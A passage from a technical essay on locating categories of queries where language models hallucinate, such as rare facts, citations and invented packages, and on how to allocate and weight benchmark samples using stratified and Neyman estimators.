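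Zeng and colleagues measured accuracy, but the same search works for hallucination if the test checks whether the hallucination rate is significantly above a threshold. With a threshold of 10%, a branch with 10 hallucinations in 50 answers passes at the usual 5% level, because a true rate of 10% would produce at least that many only 2.5% of the time. A branch with 5 in 25 has the same observed rate of 20% but doesn't pass, because a true rate of 10% would produce at least 5 about 10% of the time.

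On MATH, a set of competition problems, the tree showed that GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of problems about combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of those about geometry with trigonometry. To test the method, Zeng and colleagues simulated the results of a model with ten planted weaknesses, which EvalTree generally recovered better than two older methods did. On held-out questions, real models scored lower in the weaknesses EvalTree reported than in those the other methods reported. Zeng and colleagues also trained a model on new problems aimed at the reported weaknesses, and its accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as it did with new problems about mathematics in general. I find this last test the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what a weakness should look like.

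A model can score poorly on a branch because of how its answers were judged. Zeng and colleagues also built a tree for Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. In its branch on sensitive communication, GPT-4 ranked below much smaller models. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters had preferred the models that complied. The grader can likewise make a branch look prone to hallucination, so a tester should read some of the answers before accepting the result.

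The tree puts each question in only one place, so if the descriptions are about skills or topics, questions with false premises will again be scattered across the branches. A tester can avoid this by changing the instruction in step 1, for instance by asking the language model what the query takes for granted.

EvalTree can only find weaknesses among questions that someone has already collected. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write new ones. In each of eight rounds, GPT-4 proposed five topics and wrote about 50 questions on each, using Wikipedia articles that the tested model had no access to. The program then gave GPT-4 the model's accuracy on every topic so far and prompted it for harder topics. In history, the best model's error rate was 44% on the resulting questions, 26% on questions written without the feedback between rounds, and 10% on existing tests.

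The search found some unexpected weaknesses. Gemini Pro ranked sixth on average in existing economics tests but sixteenth on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. It also did much worse than expected on questions about the Permian extinction.

Human checkers found errors in 5% of AutoBencher's questions and answers, and in about 7% of those on history and science. Many human-written tests have similar error rates, but a search for low scores will tend to select topics with flawed questions. One published example on the Permian extinction reads "What is the 13C / 12C ratio of buried sedimentary organic matter below normal?" A model could answer well-formed questions on the subject correctly and still fail this one. Because AutoBencher scores accuracy, a tester looking for hallucinations would also have to separate false answers from abstentions.

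### Regression on features of the query

The methods described so far put each query in a group. Regression instead uses many features of the query at once, such as its length, whether it contains a number or a negation, and the rarity of the entity it is about. It estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the risk of hallucination when the others stay the same. This suits properties that occur in many topics, such as false premises.

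Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, applied it to 369,837 queries from 13 question-answering datasets. A language model marked each query for 17 linguistic features. GPT-4o then answered six paraphrases of the query, and a grader checked the answers. Watson and colleagues called a query safe if none of the six answers was a hallucination, borderline if one to three were, and risky if four or more were. They fitted this model:

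$$\log \frac{\Pr(Y \le k)}{\Pr(Y > k)} = \tau_k - (x^\top \beta + \alpha + \gamma)$$

Here $Y$ is the risk level (0, 1 or 2), $k$ is 0 or 1, and $\tau_k$ marks the boundary between levels $k$ and $k+1$. The vector $x$ lists the query's features, $\beta$ gives their effects, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ adjust for the dataset and the type of task. For a yes-or-no feature, $e^{\beta}$ is an odds ratio, the factor by which the feature multiplies the odds of a worse level.

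In a version without the terms for dataset and task, lack of specificity had an odds ratio of 2.38, so a query with a 20% chance of being risky would have a 37% chance if it were vague but otherwise the same. Answerability, having a clear answer that someone could find, had an odds ratio of 0.33. The odds ratios for rare words and presuppositions were 1.10 and 1.06. Both are statistically significant, but with this many queries almost any difference is, so the size of the effect matters more.

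The features behind those two small numbers are poor stand-ins for rare facts and false premises, the features a hallucination tester cares about. A question about an obscure village mayor may contain only common words, and most presuppositions are true. Regression can only assess measured features, so the small numbers don't show that either is harmless.

Watson and colleagues refitted the model at least 13 times, leaving out one dataset each time, to check that no single dataset was responsible for the results. The main effects kept their direction. This check doesn't protect against errors by the grader, which affect every dataset. The hallucination score gave 60% of the weight to a language model's verdict and the rest to two measures of word overlap. An answer counted as a hallucination if it scored above 50%, so the verdict alone decided every case.

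A regression at least compares queries that have a feature with queries that don't. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2025), in *Investigating Symbolic Triggers of Hallucination in Gemma Models Across HaluEval and TruthfulQA*, report only the hallucination rate among questions that contain each feature, which they call a trigger. On one dataset, the smallest Gemma model hallucinated on 84.8% of questions with modifiers, 83.9% of those with named entities and 83.2% of those with numbers. Their "modifiers" include verbs, which nearly every question contains, so 84.8% is probably close to the model's rate on the whole dataset. Without the rate for questions that lack a number, readers can't tell whether numbers make any difference.

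### Categories that appear by chance

When a tester compares many categories, some will look bad by luck. Suppose a tester sorts 1,000 answers into 40 categories of 25, and the model's true hallucination rate is 10% in every category. Each category has a 3.3% chance of showing six or more hallucinations, a rate of at least 24%, so on average about one of the 40 will. About three will show none. The tester could easily write a plausible explanation for each of these results, although the categories don't differ.

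One remedy is a stricter threshold of nine hallucinations in 25 answers, which would keep the risk of any false alarm across all 40 categories below 5%. But a category with a true rate of 24% would reach nine only about 12% of the time, so this test would miss most of the categories worth finding.

It is better to find the worst categories on one sample and confirm them on another. The tester takes the ten worst categories and draws 100 new queries from each, which doubles the number of answers to grade. If a category's true rate is 10%, the chance of 20 or more hallucinations among its 100 new answers is about 1 in 500. A category with a true rate of 24% will usually have at least 20. The published rate should come from the second sample alone. Even a category that really is bad probably reached the top ten partly by luck, so its rate in the first sample tends to be too high.

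The new queries must be sorted without looking at whether the model answered them correctly. This matters most for methods like Domino, which use the model's errors to draw category boundaries and so can more easily group unrelated failures. Zeng and colleagues place each held-out question in the tree by its description alone. The held-out questions are an important safeguard because they don't correct their binomial tests for the number of branches searched, and suggest a stricter threshold instead. AutoBencher compares 40 topics in each run, then generates a larger set of questions on the topic it selects.

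Fixed lists also need confirmation if the tester selects their worst categories. Some subtasks in *PRISM* have only 21 questions, so one answer changes the rate by almost five percentage points.

Running more models on the same questions helps less than it seems to. In *Refusing the Impossible*, all 17 models failed on 11 of the 270 prompts, and none failed on 10 others. A subcategory with ten prompts yields 170 answers, but two unusually hard prompts would raise the rate for most of the models. The margin of error should therefore reflect the number of prompts.

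### Topic or rarity?

A category can pass confirmation and still have a misleading label. Suppose a model hallucinates on 30% of queries about rare facts and 5% of queries about common ones, whatever the field. Legal queries mostly ask for rare facts, such as the holding of a minor case, while most history queries ask about well-known events:

| Field | Share of queries about rare facts | Rate on rare facts | Rate on common facts | Overall rate |
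|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 80% | 30% | 5% | 25% |
| History | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% |

Law looks two and a half times as risky as history here because of rarity, which is a confounder, a property that goes along with the field and accounts for the gap. The field itself makes no difference, even though a new sample of legal queries would show the same gap.

A tester can use the 25% figure to predict how often a law firm will meet hallucinations, as long as the mix of legal queries stays the same. But the label "law" is a poor guide for building a targeted benchmark. If a language model writes the new legal questions and chooses famous cases, the rate will drop to 5%. The benchmark will also include too few questions about rare facts in history, which are just as likely to cause hallucinations.

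To separate the effects of field and rarity, a benchmark can sort queries by both and compare fields at the same level of rarity. Fan and colleagues found that models hallucinated least in Python among the programming languages they tested, and suggested that the other languages require more niche knowledge. Testing models on obscure Python packages and on popular packages in another language would help show whether the difference comes from the language itself or from how rare the knowledge is.

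*Refusing the Impossible* uses a simple adjustment for a similar problem. Hallucination rates differed by 21 points, with a margin from 8 to 34 points, between prompts that mentioned documentation and prompts phrased as questions, possibly because one phrasing appeared more often with harder subcategories. After the researchers subtracted each subcategory's average rate, the phrasings still ranked in the same order by hallucination rate.

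When there are more than a few properties to compare, the tester can match queries instead. Ni and colleagues paired queries that led to hallucinations with similar queries that didn't. When they matched on the user's background, the situation described and the tone, the remaining differences in topic were not statistically significant. When they matched on topic, background and tone, the queries that led to hallucinations had longer and harder-to-read descriptions of the situation. The high rate for medication may therefore be partly due to how people describe medication problems. But the second comparison had only 76 pairs, and samples of that size, spread over ten topics, could easily miss a real effect of topic.

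Confounding can reverse the direction of an effect. In the pooled data of Watson and colleagues, longer queries were less risky, with an odds ratio of 0.81, but among open-ended questions the risk rose with length. The pooled figure combines open-ended questions with multiple-choice questions and questions about a supplied passage, which are safer whatever their length. A tester who relied on it would fill an open-ended benchmark with short queries and miss the longer, riskier ones.

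Statistical adjustment can't separate the effects of two properties that almost always occur together. Watson and colleagues found that answerable and unanswerable queries differed so much in other ways that few were comparable, so they report answerability as an association, not a cause. If nearly every legal query in the logs asks for a rare fact, the tester can't tell from the logs whether the legal topic itself contributes to hallucination, and has to write some legal questions about common facts to find out.

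## Which queries trigger hallucination most often

Fan and colleagues ran a small experiment that partly separates rarity from topic. They asked several models 350 short questions about art, research, geography, history and science. For art and research, they used the same question templates for real but obscure items and for items that did not exist, with 50 questions per group. The real items were works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. For example, they asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar, and which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", which doesn't exist.

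In both fields, the models hallucinated more often about the real items and abstained more often about the invented ones. This evidence is stronger than it may seem because one would expect more hallucinations about the invented items. A model can answer a question about a real painting correctly, but any definite answer about an invented painting is a hallucination.

The field seemed to make little difference, but with 50 questions in a group, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate effect. In geography, history and science, the questions mixed very obscure facts with invented ones, so only art and research allow a clean comparison. Even in those two fields, the invented titles may sound invented, and models might do worse on fakes with duller names.

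### Why rare facts invite guessing

*Why language models hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and his co-authors, starts its explanation with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. A model can work out some things from patterns, such as the plural of an unfamiliar noun, but it has to guess a stranger's birthday unless the training text contained the date.

They call the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training data the singleton rate. Leaving out some small correction terms, their result is

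$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate}$$

If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument is based on Alan Turing's method of estimating how often something new will turn up. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect the next bird to belong to a new species fairly often. Likewise, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, people will probably ask about many others that don't appear at all. A model that guesses one of those has about one chance in 365 of being right.

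The result assumes that questions come from the same distribution as the training text, that the model's probabilities are reasonably well calibrated, and that the model imitates text in which people seldom write "I don't know". Later training could teach the model to abstain. Kalai and his co-authors argue that it often doesn't, because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability $p$ of being right is then worth $p$ points on average, which is always at least as good as abstaining. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, a guess is worth

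$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

which is positive only when $p > c/(1+c)$. With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and his co-authors want benchmarks to state such a threshold in their instructions.

This fits the experiment with paintings and papers. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items, unlike invented ones, leave some trace in the training data, so a guess about them might be right. On this view, a risky query combines a name the model recognizes with a detail it never learned. However, the experiment doesn't test the cause. Citation counts are a rough proxy for how often a fact appears in the training data, and the experiment didn't vary how the models' answers were rewarded.

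Web search mostly prevents hallucination about rare facts that have a short answer somewhere on the web. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with web search on SimpleQA's short questions. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions contain errors, so models have little room left to improve on the benchmark.

### Detailed claims with citations

In the main part of *HALLUHARD*, models write long answers and have to cite a source for each factual claim. The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each in law, research and medicine, and 200 in coding. After each answer, another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up, so that every conversation has three turns. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues graded 100 conversations in each of the three text domains and all 200 in coding. These are the hallucination rates for three of the leading models:

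| Model | Medicine | Research | Law | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 74.0% | 75.3% | 33.5% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 48.8% | 52.6% | 35.6% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 84.0% | 44.8% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.2% | 29.6% | 33.0% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.9% | 84.1% | 46.0% | 31.7% | 61.9% |

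A claim counts as a hallucination if the source supports only part of it, or if the citation gets a detail such as the year wrong, so the figures for medicine don't mean that 86% of what Opus 4.5 wrote about medicine was false. All of these models date from late 2025, so the rates themselves are a poor guide to the models of autumn 2026.

Without search, the GPT-5 family's hallucination rate is as low as about 1% on LongFact, where models write long answers about well-documented topics, but the versions of GPT-5 tested in *HALLUHARD* average between 65% and 85%. The two benchmarks differ both in how obscure their questions are and in whether a claim needs a supporting citation, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributes to the gap. *HALLUHARD* asks for citations in every conversation, so it has no comparison group without them. A useful test would put the same questions to a model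 with and without the request for sources, and check the claims in both sets of answers against the same evidence.

Fan and colleagues report separately how often the reference was wrong on research questions. Since a claim has to pass both the reference check and the content check, subtracting that figure from the total gives the share of claims with a correct reference that doesn't support them:

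| Model, research questions | Wrong reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the wrong references for both models, but for GPT-5.2-thinking it hardly changed the share of claims with a real reference that didn't support them. The proportion of the model's real references that failed to support the claim fell from about two thirds to about half, but search also produced many more real references, which offset the improvement. Real references that don't support the claim may be more troublesome for readers than wrong ones, because checking that the paper exists doesn't reveal the problem.

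Fan and colleagues suggest that the gap between the models is partly due to PDFs. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. GPT cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedias and similar sources. If they are right, part of Claude's advantage comes from citing pages it could open. That is sensible, but a researcher who wants the original paper may not find Claude's answer more useful.

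Models may learn a paper's title much better than its contents because titles recur all over the web, while the details often appear only in the full text. The same pattern appears in code, where models invented functions and arguments more often than packages or imports.

### Where search and reasoning help

Search roughly halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, from 60.0% to 30.2%, but almost all of the improvement came from research and medicine. Its rate on coding rose from 25.7% to 29.0%, and GPT-5.2-thinking's rate on law rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. These rises are too small to show that search did harm, because a change of two or three points in one domain could easily be noise. When Fan and colleagues ran another model, GLM-4.7, at three temperatures (settings for how randomly a model picks its words), its average varied by no more than half a point, but its rate on law ranged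 from 64.6% to 69.4%.

Search didn't help everywhere, and it changed which categories were worst. Without search, Opus 4.5 hallucinated almost twice as often on medicine as on law. With search, law was its worst domain, and the rates for all four domains were within four percentage points of each other. A developer who weighted a benchmark toward medicine based on the model's results without search would be targeting a weakness that users of the version with search rarely encounter.

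Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, had a smaller and less regular effect. Fan and colleagues tested three models with and without it. These are the changes in percentage points when reasoning was on:

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −5.9 | −3.8 | −9.0 | −9.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −12.9 | −4.1 | +1.3 | −4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.7 | −1.5 | −0.9 | +6.8 |

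Reasoning helped both OpenAI models overall but didn't help DeepSeek. It helped little on research questions for any of these models, which would make sense if they hallucinate there because they lack the knowledge. Longer reasoning can reveal that two remembered facts conflict, but it can't recover the contents of a paper the model never learned.

More reasoning didn't reliably reduce hallucination either. On law, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% whatever the effort. Fan and colleagues point out that models write longer and more detailed answers when they reason more, which gives them more chances to make errors. That explains why an answer might contain more false claims in total, but the proportion of false claims rises only if the added claims are false more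 often than the rest. They may well be, since a model that has already given the main points has only finer details left to add.

Python is an odd exception. Reasoning raised the hallucination rates of all three models there: GPT-5 went from 28.7% to 34.7%, GPT-5.2 from 22.7% to 30.0%, and DeepSeek from 48.7% to 59.7%. Each rate comes from only about 150 answers, so the individual changes could be chance, though it is suspicious that all three rates rose. In Scala, a less common language, reasoning cut GPT-5's rate from 63.3% to 41.3%.

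Reasoning can also change how often a model abstains. On the 350 short questions, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning than without, especially on obscure facts, while the DeepSeek models abstained less with it. Fan and colleagues contrast this with *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which found that reasoning makes models abstain less. The effect seems to depend on how a developer trained the model to reason.

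### Later turns in a conversation

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates tended to rise from one turn to the next. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes, because each new answer takes the whole conversation into account. As evidence, they counted how many wrong references in the first answer to research questions were repeated in later answers. GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 (20%), and Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

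Repeated references are too few to explain much on their own. The two later turns contain up to 1,000 graded claims per model, so if each repeated reference makes one claim a hallucination, 34 of them would add about three percentage points to the hallucination rate, and 10 would add about one. This count would miss any case where a model builds on an earlier falsehood without repeating its reference.

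Hallucination may also rise in later turns because the questions get harder. In the legal domain, Fan and colleagues instructed the model playing the user to ask a follow-up that was "specific and focused on legal precedents, cases, or principles". A conversation that begins with a general rule of evidence may then move on to minor cases that apply it, and facts about those cases are rarer. Asking the same follow-ups in a fresh conversation would show whether the earlier turns or the questions themselves cause the rise.

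In coding, the hallucination rate fell over the conversation. The first request was often broad, such as building a whole application, while later ones asked for a fix to one function or an explanation of a slow query, which left less room for invented code. These later questions often concern code that is already in the conversation. More specific follow-ups had the opposite effect when they were about precedents, because they require the model to know something new.

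A targeted benchmark built from single questions would make a legal assistant look better than it is in long conversations and a coding assistant look worse.

### False premises and invented packages

In code, queries about things that don't exist often trigger hallucination, though the experiment with paintings and papers might suggest that such queries are fairly safe. Most of the prompts about nonexistent Rust packages in *Refusing the Impossible* led nearly all the models to hallucinate.

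The two kinds of query ask the model to do different things. When a user asks for the dimensions of a painting, the main issue is whether the painting exists, and a model that finds nothing can say so. A request for a program that uses a package is mainly about the program, so the model may accept the package without checking that it exists. Package names are also plausible, because developers publish new ones constantly and many follow the same naming patterns. Both explanations are guesses, but they fit the results better than a single "false premise" category would.

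A query's premise can also be doubtful rather than false. Fan and colleagues asked models for five Scala libraries that implement a gossip protocol, a way for computers in a cluster to share updates, but there may not be five. A model that can name only three must either give a short list or invent two more. Requests for a fixed number of items should probably be a separate category, in law and research as much as in code. A benchmark designer could test whether the number matters by asking for two, five and ten items on the same subject.

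*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) covers both queries that a model should answer and queries that it should decline. Its nine domains include programming, summarization and attributing scientific claims to papers. Hallucination rates varied widely by domain, and even the best models hallucinated in up to 86% of their claims in the worst domain. Larger models generally did better on queries they should answer, but not necessarily on those they should decline.

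False premises may therefore remain a problem as models grow. Fan and colleagues also cite Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), who warn in *The hallucination tax of reinforcement finetuning* that reinforcement learning can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. Fan and colleagues' own results on invented paintings are more encouraging, but they tested only a few templates in two fields.

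### Everyday conversations

All of these benchmarks use queries that researchers chose. Ren and colleagues instead labeled two answers for each of 400 real conversations by hand and found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers (31.4%). In 163 conversations (40.8%), at least one of the two answers contained a hallucination.

The conversations were sorted into 24 topics by their first query. The hallucination rate was highest, at 60%, for mathematics and number problems and for questions about dates, times and calendars. AI models and machine learning came next at 42%, followed closely by chatbots and online AI tools. The rate was 36% for medical questions, 32% for geography and world affairs, 28% for finance, and 17% for professional emails. Six topics, including jokes and several kinds of greeting, had no hallucinations.

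Each topic has about 33 answers on average, so a rate of 60% has a margin of error of roughly 17 points. Mathematics and dates are probably worse than this collection's average, but the topics with rates between 30% and 42% are too close to rank reliably.

This list looks quite different from the one in *HALLUHARD*, partly because of how Ren and colleagues define hallucination. They count any answer that conflicts with known facts, with itself or with the user's request. In one of their examples, a user asked how to make amphetamines, and the model instead described what amphetamines are. The annotators marked this as a hallucination because it didn't answer the question, although they didn't say anything in it was false. Of the 251 hallucinated answers, 85 were of this type. Without them, the overall hallucination rate would be 20.8%.

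The definition of hallucination matters even more for mathematics. One answer counted as a hallucination sets up the right equation for the bat-and-ball puzzle but then makes mistakes in the algebra. Fan and colleagues would call that faulty reasoning and exclude it. Mathematics, which ranks first among the topics, would lose many of its errors under their rules and might rank much lower.

The models are also very old. Nearly half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, and only 1.25% were with GPT-4. By 2025, leading models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so simple number problems are unlikely to be a main trigger of their hallucinations now. Ren and colleagues attribute the errors about dates to weak reasoning about time, but some may occur because a model without access to a clock can't know what day it is when a user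 asks.

The bottom of the list has probably stayed more accurate. Greetings and jokes involve few factual claims, so a model has little to hallucinate about. They make up a good part of ordinary traffic and lower the natural hallucination rate, but a targeted benchmark can safely include very few of them.

### Which triggers recur across models

Hallucination rates in medicine vary widely across these studies. The rate was 36% for the 2023 chatbots in Ren and colleagues' collection, 10.9% for Llama 3.3 on Ni and colleagues' medication queries, and 85.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 in *HALLUHARD*. Opus 4.5 is far more capable than the 2023 chatbots, but its task was harder. It had to give detailed answers to questions in the style of a written exam and support every claim with a source, while the older models mostly had to chat. A benchmark designer therefore can't judge how hard the questions are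 from a label such as "medicine".

Within one benchmark, the order of the categories is much more stable. Fan and colleagues tested 15 configurations without search, from six developers. Research and medicine had the two highest hallucination rates in all 15, and law had a higher rate than coding in all but the two DeepSeek models. The coding rates are per answer, a harsher measure than the per-claim rates used for the other domains, so the gap between coding and those domains would probably be wider if all were measured the same way.

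Larger models improved least in the domains with the highest hallucination rates. Between GPT-5-nano, the smallest version, and the full GPT-5, the hallucination rate fell from 77.3% to 52.8% on law and from 71.0% to 50.3% on coding, but only from 95.3% to 92.8% on medicine. Nearly every model also hallucinated more about rare programming languages. GPT-5 hallucinated in 28.7% of its answers about Python and in more than 60% of those about Elixir and Scala. Claude Opus 4.5 had a smaller gap, with 20.0% for Python and between 23% and 30% for the others.

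Requests for rare details are the best-supported trigger, and the pattern holds across developers, model sizes and subjects. Search reduces hallucination a great deal when the answer is short and easy to find, but less when the model has to report a long document's contents accurately. Models often invent references without search, but fairly rarely with it. The evidence on false premises is mixed, and the high hallucination rates on arithmetic depend on both old models and a broad definition of hallucination.

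Much less evidence by category exists for models released in 2026. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models in artificial worlds whose true state is known, which avoids having to find evidence for obscure claims. In its grid worlds, each setting combines a level with a way of writing the world out as text. On the twelve hardest settings, with thinking on, GPT-5.5 averaged 17.1%, Claude Opus 4.6 17.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 17.9%.

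Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 have nearly equal average hallucination rates but quite different weaknesses. In one setting, Sonnet 4.6 hallucinated 50.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 25.0%. In another, GPT-5.5 hallucinated 22.9% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 only 1.5%. Across all twelve settings, their rates have a correlation of about 0.65, so a setting that is hard for one is usually, but not always, hard for the other.

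The grid worlds in *HalluWorld* differ greatly from questions about case law, and they test whether a model keeps track of a given world rather than whether it knows obscure facts. Even so, the results suggest how much of a list of triggers will apply to new models. A developer can reasonably assume that a new model will struggle with rare details, because nearly every earlier one did. But the developer has to measure again which setting or subject is worst for each model, using the same search tools and reasoning settings as its users.

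## How to weight a benchmark toward failing categories

Once a tester knows where a model hallucinates most, they still have to decide how many test queries to draw from each category (the sampling allocation) and how much each category counts in the final score (the score weight). Testers often confuse the two because, in a plain average over all queries, a category with 45% of the queries also gets 45% of the weight.

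A benchmark can oversample failing categories and still report the natural hallucination rate. The earlier chatbot hallucinates on 2% of everyday questions, 20% of questions about niche facts and 40% of citation requests, which make up 80%, 15% and 5% of its traffic. If a tester draws 100 everyday questions, 450 about niche facts and 450 citation requests, and finds 2, 90 and 180 hallucinated answers, the plain average is 27.2%. If the tester multiplies each category's rate by its traffic share and adds up the results, the same 1,000 answers give the natural rate of 6.6%.

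### Estimating the natural rate from an uneven sample

Statisticians call the categories strata and the reweighted average a stratified estimator:

$$\hat H = \sum_k w_k \hat h_k$$

Here $\hat h_k$ is the hallucination rate that the tester observed in category $k$, and $w_k$ is the category's traffic share. The estimate is right on average for any allocation, as long as the tester draws at random within each category and takes at least one query from each. The allocation only affects how far a single estimate is likely to be from the truth. With $n_k$ queries in category $k$, its variance is

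$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat H) = \sum_k \frac{w_k^2\, h_k(1-h_k)}{n_k}$$

The square root of the variance is the standard error, roughly the typical size of the error due to random sampling. The formula treats each answer as either hallucinated or not, so it suits response-level rates. For claim-level rates, the tester has to measure how much the rate varies between answers, because claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together.

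Drawing 1,000 queries from the logs without regard to category gives a standard error of 0.79 percentage points. Fixing the category counts at 800, 150 and 50, in proportion to traffic, lowers it to 0.72, because the sample can no longer contain too many citation requests by chance.

In 1934, Jerzy Neyman published an allocation that does better. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, explain it one query at a time. Adding a query to a category that already has $n_k$ reduces the variance by

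$$\frac{w_k^2\, h_k(1-h_k)}{n_k(n_k+1)}$$

With the proportional allocation, one more citation request would reduce the variance 12 times as much as one more everyday question. A tester who starts with one query per category and always adds the next one where it helps most will end up with the best possible allocation, which apart from rounding is

$$n_k \propto w_k\sqrt{h_k(1-h_k)}$$

For the chatbot, this gives 570 everyday questions, 305 about niche facts and 125 citation requests. The everyday questions still get the most, despite their low hallucination rate, because they make up most of the traffic. The square root is largest when the rate is 50%, so Neyman allocation gives more queries to categories where the outcome is uncertain, which aren't always those where the model hallucinates most. A category with a hallucination rate of 95% gets the same number of queries as an equally common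 one with a rate of 5%.

The table compares four ways to divide the 1,000 queries. The last column is for the targeted score, which gives everyday questions a weight of 10% and the other two categories 45% each:

| Everyday / niche / citations | Standard error of natural rate | Standard error of citation rate | Standard error of targeted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 / 150 / 50 (proportional) | 0.72 points | 6.9 points | 3.4 points |
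| 570 / 305 / 125 (Neyman) | 0.62 points | 4.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 400 / 300 / 300 (compromise) | 0.67 points | 2.8 points | 1.6 points |
| 100 / 450 / 450 (heavy targeting) | 1.16 points | 2.3 points | 1.3 points |

Heavy targeting makes the estimates for weak categories more precise but the estimate of the natural rate less precise. It cuts the standard error for citations from 6.9 points to 2.3, but it estimates the natural rate only as precisely as about 380 queries sampled in proportion to traffic would. Everyday questions account for 93% of the variance in that estimate. Because the benchmark has only 100 of them, each hallucinated answer to one moves the estimated natural rate by 0.8 points, 72 times as much as a hallucinated answer to a citation request. There is also a 13% chance that the tester sees no hallucinated everyday answers and concludes that the rate for everyday questions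 is zero.

The compromise, which moderately oversamples risky categories, is usually the better choice. Here it estimates the natural rate more precisely than the proportional allocation does, because the proportional allocation uses too many queries on everyday questions. It also keeps most of the precision on citations that heavy targeting provides.

*LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) describes using stratified samples for another kind of evaluation, measuring the quality of search results. When people labeled the results, Pinterest couldn't afford enough queries to fill many narrow strata. Once a language model did the labeling, the company could use much larger stratified samples, and the smallest difference it could detect shrank by about a factor of ten. Pinterest grouped queries with its own topic classifier because it was easier to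 connect to its other systems, although another grouping reduced variance the most. This seems reasonable because a slightly worse grouping makes the estimate a little less precise but doesn't bias it.

### Choosing an allocation before the rates are known

Neyman's formula requires the hallucination rates the test is meant to measure, so evaluators usually start with a small pilot sample from each category and use its rough rates to allocate the rest. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese language models, first draws 5% of the questions in each category, then gives more of the remaining budget to the categories where a model's results vary most. Its score weights stay fixed at each category's share of the full question set, so the allocation can change without changing what the score measures.

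Because *ReLE* does this for each model separately, two models may answer different questions. This approach saves money when measuring one model, but a comparison is usually more precise if both models answer the same questions, because some of the random variation from question selection then cancels out.

A small pilot can lead the formula to undersample an important category. With 20 pilot queries per category, there is a 67% chance that none of the everyday answers contains a hallucination. The estimated rate is then zero, so $h_k(1-h_k)$ is zero and the formula assigns no further queries to a category with 80% of the traffic. If the tester follows it, the estimate of the natural rate has a standard error of 2.5 points, four times the best possible, and a variance 16 times as large. Morikawa and colleagues report failures on this scale in their experiments, where rules that used the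 estimated variances from sparse pilots without adjustment could do more than ten times worse.

The paper's method, TS-Neyman, updates the allocation after every query. It draws a plausible variance for each category at random, from a wide range if the category has few queries and a narrow one if it has many. It then adds the next query to the category where, given those draws, it would help most. A category that looks safe after 20 queries therefore still gets more. On a test with yes-or-no errors like those in a hallucination benchmark, the method came within about 15% of the efficiency of an allocation based on the true variances.

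A simpler method is to add one imaginary hallucinated answer and one imaginary sound answer to each category before applying Neyman's formula. If the 20-query pilot yields 0, 4 and 8 hallucinated answers, the estimated rates become 4.5%, 22.7% and 40.9%, and the formula gives about 656, 247 and 97 queries. The standard error is then 0.63 points, almost as good as the 0.62 achievable if the true rates were known.

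The cost of checking an answer can also differ between categories. An answer full of citations takes much longer to check than one naming the capital of Peru. Morikawa and colleagues show that the tester should then divide each category's allocation by the square root of its cost per query. If citation answers cost four times as much to check as the others, the number drawn, relative to the other categories, should be half what Neyman's formula gives.

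A model may answer the same query differently each time, so a tester also has to decide how often to repeat each one. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, ran every question a few times, then used the remaining runs on questions the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Compared with equal repetition, this reduced the variance by 12.8% on average with a budget of 8 runs per question and by 33.6% with 64. But it only makes the score on a fixed set of questions more precise. A tester who wants to know the rate across all legal queries usually learns more from a new legal query than from another run of an old one, because repetition can't correct for an unlucky choice of questions.

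### Weighting single queries

A tester can give each query its own chance of selection instead of sorting queries into categories. This approach, called active testing, uses a surrogate, usually a model that takes little compute to run, to predict which queries the tested model will get wrong. The tester picks likely failures more often and corrects for this oversampling afterwards.

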